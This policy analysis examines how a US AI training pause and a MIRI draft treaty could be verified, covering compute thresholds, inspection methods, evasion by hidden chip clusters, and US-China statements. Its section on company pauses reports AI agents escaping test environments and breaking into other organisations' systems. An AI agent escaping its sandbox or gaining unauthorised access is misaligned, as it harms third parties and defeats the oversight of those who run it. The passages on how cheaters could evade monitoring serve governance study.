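The Sanders-Casar bill puts its threshold at 10^25 operations. In training, an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. A run at the threshold therefore takes

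10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days.

The table shows that work divided among sites of different sizes. The power figures are scaled from Scher and Thiergart's estimate of about 6 megawatts (MW) for 5,000 chips, and the last column combines their assessment with that of Scher and colleagues.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Power needed | Could a foreign government find the site? |
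|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 1.2 MW | Unclear |
| 5,000 | 58 days | 6 MW | Probably not from its power use |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 12 MW | Probably |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 120 MW | Yes |
| 300,000 | About 1 day | 360 MW | Yes |

These times may be overestimates. Scher and colleagues assume that chips using less precise arithmetic do about 10^15 useful operations a second, which would cut the month on 10,000 chips to about 12 days.

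Baker and colleagues noted that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. A data centre of that size is easy to spot, but it can finish a prohibited run in a day or so. Monthly inspections would confirm that the building existed but could easily miss the run, so inspectors would need continuous evidence of what the chips were doing.

That evidence would also have to be quite precise. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 3 million chip-days, so a run at the threshold uses just under 10% of the total. With 300,000 chips, it uses about 3%. The owner of a very large site could therefore hide a prohibited run inside a fairly small error in the accounts, even if the rest of the site did what the owner had reported.

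At the other end of the table, the main difficulty is finding the chips. A month-long run needs about 10,000 chips, close to the size of the smallest site that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find reliably. Developers can also train one model across several sites, so a state might use clusters that are each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart think a determined government could probably hide clusters of about 5,000 chips if it already had the chips.

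Algorithmic progress makes all of this harder. Scher and colleagues use estimates that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. After two years, a developer could match a model that takes 10^25 operations today with about 1.1 × 10^24, which some 1,100 chips could perform in a month. The government could lower the cap to keep up, as the bill's annual adjustment might allow, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites, which they may miss.

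A cap of 10^25 is fairly permissive. Scher and colleagues estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, at about 4 × 10^24, so a company could train a model on that scale without reaching the bill's threshold.

### What inspectors could use now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary national intelligence. The other three are security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A cheating state will look for the weakest of the four verification tasks. If inspectors would catch 90% of prohibited runs in known data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, a careful cheat would hide its chips and face a 30% risk of being caught.

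Verification methods that depend on people are the closest to ready because they need little new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal they are. The form of the halt matters more for these methods than for the technical ones. An engineer who sees a run above a published cap knows it is illegal. Under an affirmative requirement, the engineer would also have to know whether the company had approval, and might reasonably assume it did.

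To check the work of a known data centre, inspectors start with the owner's report of every large job, including its code and data. Sensors record the chips' power draw, or devices copy a random sample of the traffic between chips. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen parts of the reported jobs on separate computers to see whether they get roughly the same results. Finally, they add up the computing the reported jobs required and compare it with what the chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a prohibited run, the data centre passes.

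Each step has unsolved problems. An owner might invent a record of a job that never ran, and inspectors need further tests to catch this. Both governments would also have to trust the computers that repeat the work, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. They see promise in a simpler method, which limits how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips. With today's methods, training a large model requires moving far more data between chips than running a finished one does. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could still run a finished model for users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Engineers could probably impose this limit with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

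Security features inside the chips could in principle give the clearest view of what the chips are computing. Several manufacturers already offer or plan Confidential Computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group. The pilot is encouraging for tests between partners, but much less so for inspections between rivals. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features, and that manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after sale. Replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

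Work from 2026 has filled in some of the designs, but the main gaps remain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews proposals for chips that count their own operations and cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms are at "low technological readiness", with no working prototypes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, so that inspectors can check the owner's report against raw evidence. The method covers only computers that inspectors already know about, so hidden ones would require other methods.

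Scher and Thiergart propose finding hidden computing by tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. This would not cover chips that owners already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The difference between those figures, 900,000 chips, is 90 times the 10,000 needed to perform 10^25 operations in a month, although many of those chips may be in ordinary commercial use.

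Researchers disagree about how soon verification could work. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even in the very near future, because physical access to data centres can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until research advances substantially. The two views are compatible if inspectors can go almost anywhere, but governments would have to agree to that access.

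Even imperfect inspection could be worth more than a declaration. In the earlier example with invented figures, a rival put the chance that the other state was sincere at 75% after a declared halt and 56% after an undeclared one. Suppose that every insincere state cheats, that inspectors catch 70% of cheats and never accuse an honest state, and that they find nothing. The rival's trust in the undeclared halt then becomes

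0.56 / (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.3) = about 81%,

which is higher than its trust in a declared halt that nobody has inspected. The same inspection would raise trust in the declared halt to about 91%.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft describes a verified halt in fair detail. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller runs would not. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of them are already public and cannot be recalled.

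Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At the faster chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, though a more gradual timetable in an appendix allows two years for the smallest. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. If they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn it off.

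The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Blocking one would look suspicious, and the other government might treat the refusal as a breach, but it would have to decide what to do next without evidence from the site. The draft allows sabotage and military strikes against illegal development as a last resort, which makes a mistaken accusation very dangerous.

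The treaty would still require some judgement. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve runs in the middle band, and developers could use only techniques on an agreed list for these runs. Officials could also pause a run that showed worrying abilities. These rules add a small affirmative safety requirement to the numerical cap. But the two governments would make the judgement together, so neither would have to guess how the other's regulator had reached its decision.

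The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap steadily less effective. The restriction covers research that "would materially advance" towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Deciding what meets that standard takes judgment, and research can leave little physical trace. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, auditors placed inside some organisations and checks on where researchers work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. A large state could track 5,000 people, but doing so would be intrusive and would miss a newcomer with a good idea.

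Companies could also use existing models to do the forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan users' requests and models' answers for signs of it. Many companies already scan for other prohibited uses and could add this one fairly easily, but proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covers everything would be much harder. Verifying a declared halt that has to last for years therefore requires some of the same disputed judgements as verifying an undeclared one.

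### Why inspection might reveal too much

A government may refuse inspection even if it intends to comply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. For some weapons no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so the states keep arming even though each would gain from a deal. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, explains that information collected to check an agreement can also expose other military capabilities or targets.

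Inspections can reveal the secrets they are meant to check, and this problem is severe for AI. Counting a warhead doesn't give the inspector the warhead, but anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model. An inspector who reads training code may learn methods that took a company years to develop. The leading country would have more of these secrets to lose under equal inspection rights, so it might reasonably ask to grant narrower access than it wants in the other country. The rival would see that as a sign of cheating.

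The locations of data centres are less sensitive. An enemy could use a list of them to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

Verifying a cap reveals less about a state's models than verifying a refusal under an affirmative requirement. Under a cap, the state has to show how much computing it did and that none of it was a large training run. Inspectors might have to look inside some jobs to be sure, but they don't need to know what the resulting models can do. Under an affirmative requirement, the regulator's files describe those capabilities. If a company failed because its model gave useful help with a biological weapon, a rival would learn what to build from the same evidence that would convince it the refusal was real. A government could show the refusal letter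 and withhold the test results, but then the rival couldn't tell a real failure from a staged one.

Technology might ease the conflict. Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments help guard a small group of computers. The inspected state would load its models and records, the inspectors would run their tests, and the computers would output little more than "pass" or "fail". This could work for safety tests as well as for compute accounts, but a "pass" would reassure the rival only if both sides had agreed on what the test should measure. The less intrusive methods are also the least developed. For now, the alternative is to have foreign inspectors in the building, the arrangement a security service would most dislike.

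### Is a total stop easier to check than a limit?

Checking that a data centre is switched off is much easier than checking what it is doing. Idle chips use little power and send no data, so inspectors can treat any sustained activity as a violation without reading code or repeating a job. A total stop therefore largely avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, at least in known data centres. Small violations are also easier to detect than when thousands of permitted jobs are running, because inspectors who rely on samples can then mistake a small violation for ordinary error.

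A halt to frontier training would still allow other uses of AI. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies could keep running the models they had already released, on chips that can also train new ones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to limit costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Turning off every AI chip would solve the inspectors' problem, but it would also shut down the whole AI industry, including hospital and research systems that threaten nobody.

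Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI system than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. A halt on training new large models would therefore be easiest to verify if it began before existing models could do much of the research needed to improve themselves.

A broader ban can be harder to verify, though. The Sanders-Casar pause also forbids anyone to modify or fine-tune a covered model. Fine-tuning can take a tiny fraction of the original training compute, so inspectors looking for large runs would miss it. Even a job of 10^23 operations, MIRI's limit for further training of existing models, takes 1,000 chips less than three days. A rival probably couldn't verify every clause of the American pause. It might do better to verify only the ban on large new runs and accept some uncertainty about the rest.

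Switching chips off also does not reveal undeclared chips, and it is quick to reverse. A state that turned 100,000 chips back on could complete a run at the bill's threshold in about three days, perhaps before the rival's leaders had agreed on a response. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments instead destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they think monitoring can work and because the chips have many safe uses.

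### What a declared halt adds to inspection

With a published cap, inspectors know what to look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that once an agreement sets a threshold, inspectors must verify all the computing capacity large enough to exceed it, and the agreement must specify which types of chip they will track. A statute could set the threshold and list the chip types. Two governments could then argue about whether the threshold was low enough before either had to let an inspector in. If the halt were undeclared, they would have to agree on what had stopped before they could have that argument.

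A declared halt also creates public records. If an American court fined a company for an illegal training run, Chinese officials could read the judgment and see that the law was being enforced. A year without prosecutions would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that everyone was obeying the law or that nobody was enforcing it. A fixed end date would also help, since the rival could plan its inspections around it and wouldn't have to treat every new construction project as preparation for an early restart. Neither the Sanders-Casar pause nor MIRI's draft has an end date, but under MIRI's draft a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters.

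None of this tells a rival much about secret or military projects. A statute gives prosecutors power over companies, but the prosecutors work for the government that might be cheating. That government could exempt a classified programme or leave it alone. The public record would look the same in both cases, with companies obeying the law and courts punishing those that didn't. MIRI's draft is meant to cover military computing, but it provides for more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. That may be the only way to get defence ministries to agree, but inspections could then be weakest where a rival most expects cheating.

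Secret projects are as hard to detect under an undeclared halt as under a declared one, and the rival loses most of the help it would have had in verifying everything else. It can still use satellites, informants and records of chip sales without anyone's permission. Those methods can find a large data centre, but Baker and colleagues stress that learning how its owner uses it is a big step further. Doing that reliably usually requires the owner's cooperation, and the owner would need some reason to cooperate with a foreign check on a halt that its own government denies.

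### Whether a safety regime would prepare the inspectors

Supporters of safety requirements could reply that a treaty needs experienced inspectors, reporting duties and a register of chips, and that a licensing system would build them. A government that had licensed developers for three years could offer these to a treaty body, while one that banned large training runs tomorrow might have none of them. Scher and Thiergart lend this some support. Many verification methods suit both domestic rules and international agreements, and most need years of development, so they think early work could be crucial even if a country only wants to regulate its own companies.

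Export controls could have the same effect. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks the United States could introduce in about a year to establish whether exported chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for prohibited purposes. The US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking, and Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor future agreements on AI. But these checks would begin with American chips abroad, while a rival would mostly want to know about the chips inside the United States.

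A licensing system's usefulness for verification depends on the work its staff do. If they only read safety cases and argue with companies about test results, they will learn little about finding an undeclared cluster. If the law also makes every owner of a large cluster register it and report its use, they will build much of what a treaty needs. A statute that openly declares a halt could impose the same duties, so the advantage comes from the reporting rules, not from leaving the halt undeclared. The Sanders-Casar bill would have its new department hire staff and write rules during the pause.

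Domestic inspectors have an easier job than treaty inspectors. A company that lies to its regulator has to hide chips from a government that can search its offices and question its suppliers, but under a treaty, that government might be the one hiding the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore suggests counters adapted from existing chips for domestic rules, where the owners cooperate, and sealed monitoring devices for agreements between states. China would have little reason to accept readings from a counter that an American company had installed and an American agency had checked. It would want its own inspectors or devices it had helped design, and the United States would want the same in China. A licensing agency could shorten treaty negotiations because it would know where the chips are and which checks companies can tolerate, but only if its government was willing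 to tell the rival what the checks were for.

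## What governments and companies have said and done about AI pauses

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has halted AI development, so neither has offered to let the other verify a halt. But politicians and officials in both countries have said a good deal about pauses, and in the summer of 2026 two American companies briefly stopped some of their own work. People who talk about a pause give up little by doing so, and they may be addressing voters, investors or the other side's negotiators. The companies did give something up when they stopped work, but their reasons had little to do with China.

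### The American dispute over stopping first

In mid-September, shortly before he and Sanders introduced their bill, Casar told a conference in Washington that he wanted to pair a pause with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", MeriTalk reported. By protecting Americans now, he said, "we show China that we're serious about getting to a deal". He also said a pause would slow Chinese developers, because they train their models on American ones.

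Casar offered no evidence that a pause would show China the United States was serious. Signalling theory gives the idea some support, since the United States is ahead and would give up part of its lead before getting anything in return. But he described the limits as protection for Americans, and a government might adopt such limits whatever it intended towards China. Officials in Beijing would also know that the president opposed the bill. If Congress passed it over his objections, they would learn that Congress was serious, but not whether the people who had to negotiate and enforce the treaty were serious too.

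There is more evidence that Chinese developers learn from American models. In September three US security agencies accused them of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The technique, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, but said distillation is common among AI companies.

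None of this shows how much of China's progress depends on copying. Access to American models is also hard to cut off. Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, but that doesn't seem to have stopped them effectively, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Under the bill, American companies could keep running the models they had already released, so Chinese developers could keep learning from them for some time, and a short pause might slow those developers very little.

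Casar's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If a U.S. pause automatically slows Chinese developers, Washington can't treat a Chinese slowdown as evidence that Beijing has decided to reciprocate. And a politician who recommends a pause because it would slow China gives Beijing a reason to see the pause as containment.

The bill's opponents predict that China would carry on. Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, said in a statement that China would not stop "simply because the United States does" and that the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage. Representative Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told the conference where Casar spoke that expecting China to copy American limits was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous". President Trump said restrictions would benefit China, and dismissed warnings of catastrophe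 as a "HOAX".

None of the three offered evidence either. Guthrie also answered a weaker argument than the one Casar made. Casar relied on a verified treaty rather than Chinese altruism, although the American pause would begin before any treaty existed. Whether China would gain a decisive lead depends on how far ahead the United States is and how long it pauses, and the opponents gave no figure for either.

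China's recent behaviour gives some support to their prediction. Hajdari (2026) found in a Euronews article, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, that by late July Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. But American companies were still racing at the time, so this is weak evidence of what China would do if they stopped. In the race models, many laggards that race against an active leader would stop if the leader did.

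The dispute about China is partly about how dangerous AI is. In the race models, that danger strongly affects whether a rival exploits a halt. Castro considers many of the worst risks speculative, while Casar compares the race to a car heading for a cliff. Each seems to assume that Beijing sees the danger roughly as he does.

A third position comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Its essay *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour before the Sanders-Casar bill, opposes a ban on new American data centres and calls it unilateral disarmament. It argues that companies would put the money into better algorithms instead, and cites estimates by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 developing GPT-2, an early language model, and that training an equivalent now costs about $73. These figures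 are good evidence that companies could make progress without new data centres, though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the savings on a frontier model may be quite different. The essay's claim that China would have no reason to stop rests on reasoning about incentives, much like Castro's.

Leahy and Alfour nevertheless think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it. For data centres and existing models, which have military and economic uses, they want agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so no country would have to stop while its rivals continued. But a pause that all sides join at once reveals little about anyone's intentions, so trust would have to come almost entirely from verification. Their reasoning favours the Sanders-Casar bill's permanent ban and counts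 against its one-sided pause.

### What China has said

China's leaders want AI to stay under human control, but they haven't proposed that anyone stop developing it. In a long speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures "to forestall loss of control" (official *Full text*, 2026). He also urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open-source AI, and said he wanted the technology to advance with "both speed and stability". He didn't mention a pause or a limit on training.

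Specialists on China disagree about how much to read into the phrase "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She doubts it shows concern about the dangers Western safety researchers discuss, because an essay in the party's main theory journal a day earlier suggested a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group suggests that Chinese officials treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are close to the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

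Xi's speech suggests that Beijing sees some danger in AI, perhaps more than it used to, but gives no sign that it sees enough to give up a chance to overtake the United States.

China's support for open models would give it more to lose from a pause. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the same collection that the models' popularity gives China an unusual chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Stopping new releases would put that chance at risk, but if Chinese companies stopped only training, they could keep distributing the models they have. A halt would also be somewhat easier to notice because Chinese companies release models openly, though foreigners couldn't tell whether the companies had stopped training or had started keeping their best models secret.

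China already has part of what it would need for an undeclared halt. Hajdari reports that Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release. Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities and stricter rules on what companies may release. If officials quietly stopped approving stronger models, American analysts would have to work out why, as governments tried to do when European crop approvals stopped. But the reviews apply before release, not before training, and they don't cover changes that a company makes afterwards.

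Beijing prefers to discuss AI rules in bodies it helped to design. On July 16, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan but not the United States, so the two leading AI powers can't at present use the organisation to negotiate a bargain. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network formed in 2025 from existing universities and research institutes. Its members could join technical talks with foreign scientists, but the association isn't a regulator and can't halt a Chinese developer.

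Chinese officials have responded to American calls for a slowdown, sometimes indirectly. On June 4 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The next day Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should not become an arena of confrontation and was not the preserve of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Mao was answering a question that Xinhua describes only as related to AI, so the statement may not have been a response to Anthropic.

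China responded more clearly to Amodei's essay of September 12. ABC News reports that he called for a global slowdown, which he said would need China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

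Both responses objected to containment, and neither addressed whether China would slow down if the United States did. Because Amodei had proposed the slowdown together with chip controls, outsiders can't tell how Beijing would have answered a slowdown proposed alone. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. The Sanders-Casar plan could draw the same response because it also includes export controls.

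The closest thing to a Chinese condition appeared on August 30 in a post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster CCTV. Officials often use the account to signal policy. Bloomberg reports that the post demanded proof that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. It also called for the participants to decide jointly what counts as a real security threat and what is only competition.

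In the post, the account set a condition for talking about AI but did not offer to stop developing it. If Beijing means it, a published American safety law would help more than an unacknowledged halt, because American diplomats could show it to their Chinese counterparts. Such a law might meet the condition without requiring any developer to stop. But the post appeared less than four weeks before a summit, when both sides had reason to ask for more than they expected to get. China also agreed to a dialogue in September without any new American audit law.

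### The dialogue between the two governments

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold regular talks on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which each describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called it AI and said the exchange would take place in November.

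Neither announcement mentioned a pause, a limit on development or any form of verification. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing later said it respected the American wording but continued to use its own. The difference in wording did no harm here, but in a treaty banning superintelligence, it could leave the two governments disagreeing about whether the ban covered existing systems.

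Even the incident channel needed rules that neither country had announced. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to share. His example was an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. On November 17, 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

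Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had set out modest aims on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would teach each side something about what the other's regulators look for. That could eventually help a government interpret a rival's safety rule, but it would reveal little about whether anyone had stopped training.

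The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a wider agreement on safety than Bessent did.

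These accounts describe a conversation between leaders but don't make clear whether the dialogue also included a separate session with technical staff. The military agreement builds on an understanding from 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to develop more capable systems. Neither country could easily check in advance that the other would comply, since it is hard to distinguish an officer who approves an AI system's recommendation without reading it from one who makes the decision.

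Neither government has publicly tied restraint in developing AI to restraint by the other. Bessent said their competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, Washington had tightened its controls by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

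The new chip rules are probably better evidence of American priorities than the statements in Shenzhen, because they cost American companies sales and took effect without Chinese consent. Chinese officials would probably judge an American halt against that record, and a halt under an administration that was still tightening chip controls could look like an attempt to freeze the American lead. The controls also give Washington something to offer in exchange for a matching halt, but no reports from Shenzhen suggest that either leader raised the idea. The two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

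### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies also have to choose whether to stop alone or wait for others. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". More than 1,200 people had signed when Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

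The petition is good evidence that many people inside the industry are worried, but weaker evidence of what their companies would do. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so its employees could sign at little risk. A company may also benefit from asking for a rule that binds everyone, because it gets credit for caution and doesn't have to slow down until the rule exists.

The petition followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) give further details. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. Anthropic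 described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported a broader stop at OpenAI in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Date of announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | August 18 |
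| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | August 18 |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | August 31 |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident of additional safeguards | By September 25 |

The public accounts of all four pauses rest on what the companies said. Outside researchers published reports on the Hugging Face attack in late August, but they investigated what the agents had done, not whether training had stopped. Customers couldn't have noticed a halt in training either, since they kept the models they were using.

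No one could have inferred a two-week pause from the timing of new models either. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in late June and began releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, about ten weeks later, on September 3. If a company released major models at irregular intervals averaging ten weeks, the chance of no release in a given two-week period would be e^(−2/10), or about 82%. Competitors therefore learned of the pauses mainly from the announcements.

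No competitor publicly stopped in response. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on August 21, when OpenAI's largest run was still on hold. Google announced a new frontier model on September 30, days after OpenAI's broader stop, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). These releases don't show that either company sped up to exploit the pauses, since a model takes months to prepare and both had probably planned theirs earlier.

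Anthropic and OpenAI each had their own reason to pause, though Anthropic's pause might look like a response to OpenAI's. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Meta also delayed a model. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited safety and security, and implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. When several developers have similar accidents in the same summer, they may all slow down without any of them reciprocating. Two governments could do the same after a shared scare, and might then wrongly believe they had struck a bargain.

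The pauses undercut the claim that no company can stop alone, at least for short stops. OpenAI held back its largest run while its competitors kept working, and released Astra within a week of restarting the run. A company that delays for a few weeks may lose some sales and part of its lead, but a government that stopped its whole industry for a year would risk much more. Companies also have less reason than states to fear that a rival will use the time to attack them. Both American companies could expect their own government to limit what the other did with a lead, while the United States and China have no government above them.

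### Amodei's essay and a pledge that OpenAI matched

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that Beijing objected to, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

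This is the only company step in 2026 that a competitor clearly matched. It fits Osgood's method of small, announced steps. Altman could match it within days because Anthropic had said exactly what it would do. The companies described the August pauses only after starting them, so nobody could have matched those in that way.

But the pledge was also easy to match. It didn't require OpenAI to delay a model, and both companies were under public pressure after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Altman had been discussing a slower pace with the White House since the summer, so he may have wanted outside evaluators anyway. Neither company committed to acting alone on the two steps that would slow development.

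Amodei's position also shows how much the wording of such proposals matters. Anthropic called in June for a way to pause AI development worldwide, and he argued in September for a slower pace. By November 30 he had rejected a pause but proposed safety thresholds that could amount to one. These positions may be consistent, since a company can want the means to pause without wanting to use them yet. But a foreign government that relied on the June statement could easily have misjudged what Anthropic would support by the end of the year.

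Evaluators inside the companies could make later pauses easier to check, depending on what the companies let them see. Evaluators who review only finished models would know little about a training run in progress, but those with access to records of the company's chip use could confirm that a run had stopped and report when it resumed. China would still have to trust evaluators admitted by American companies or ask to send its own.
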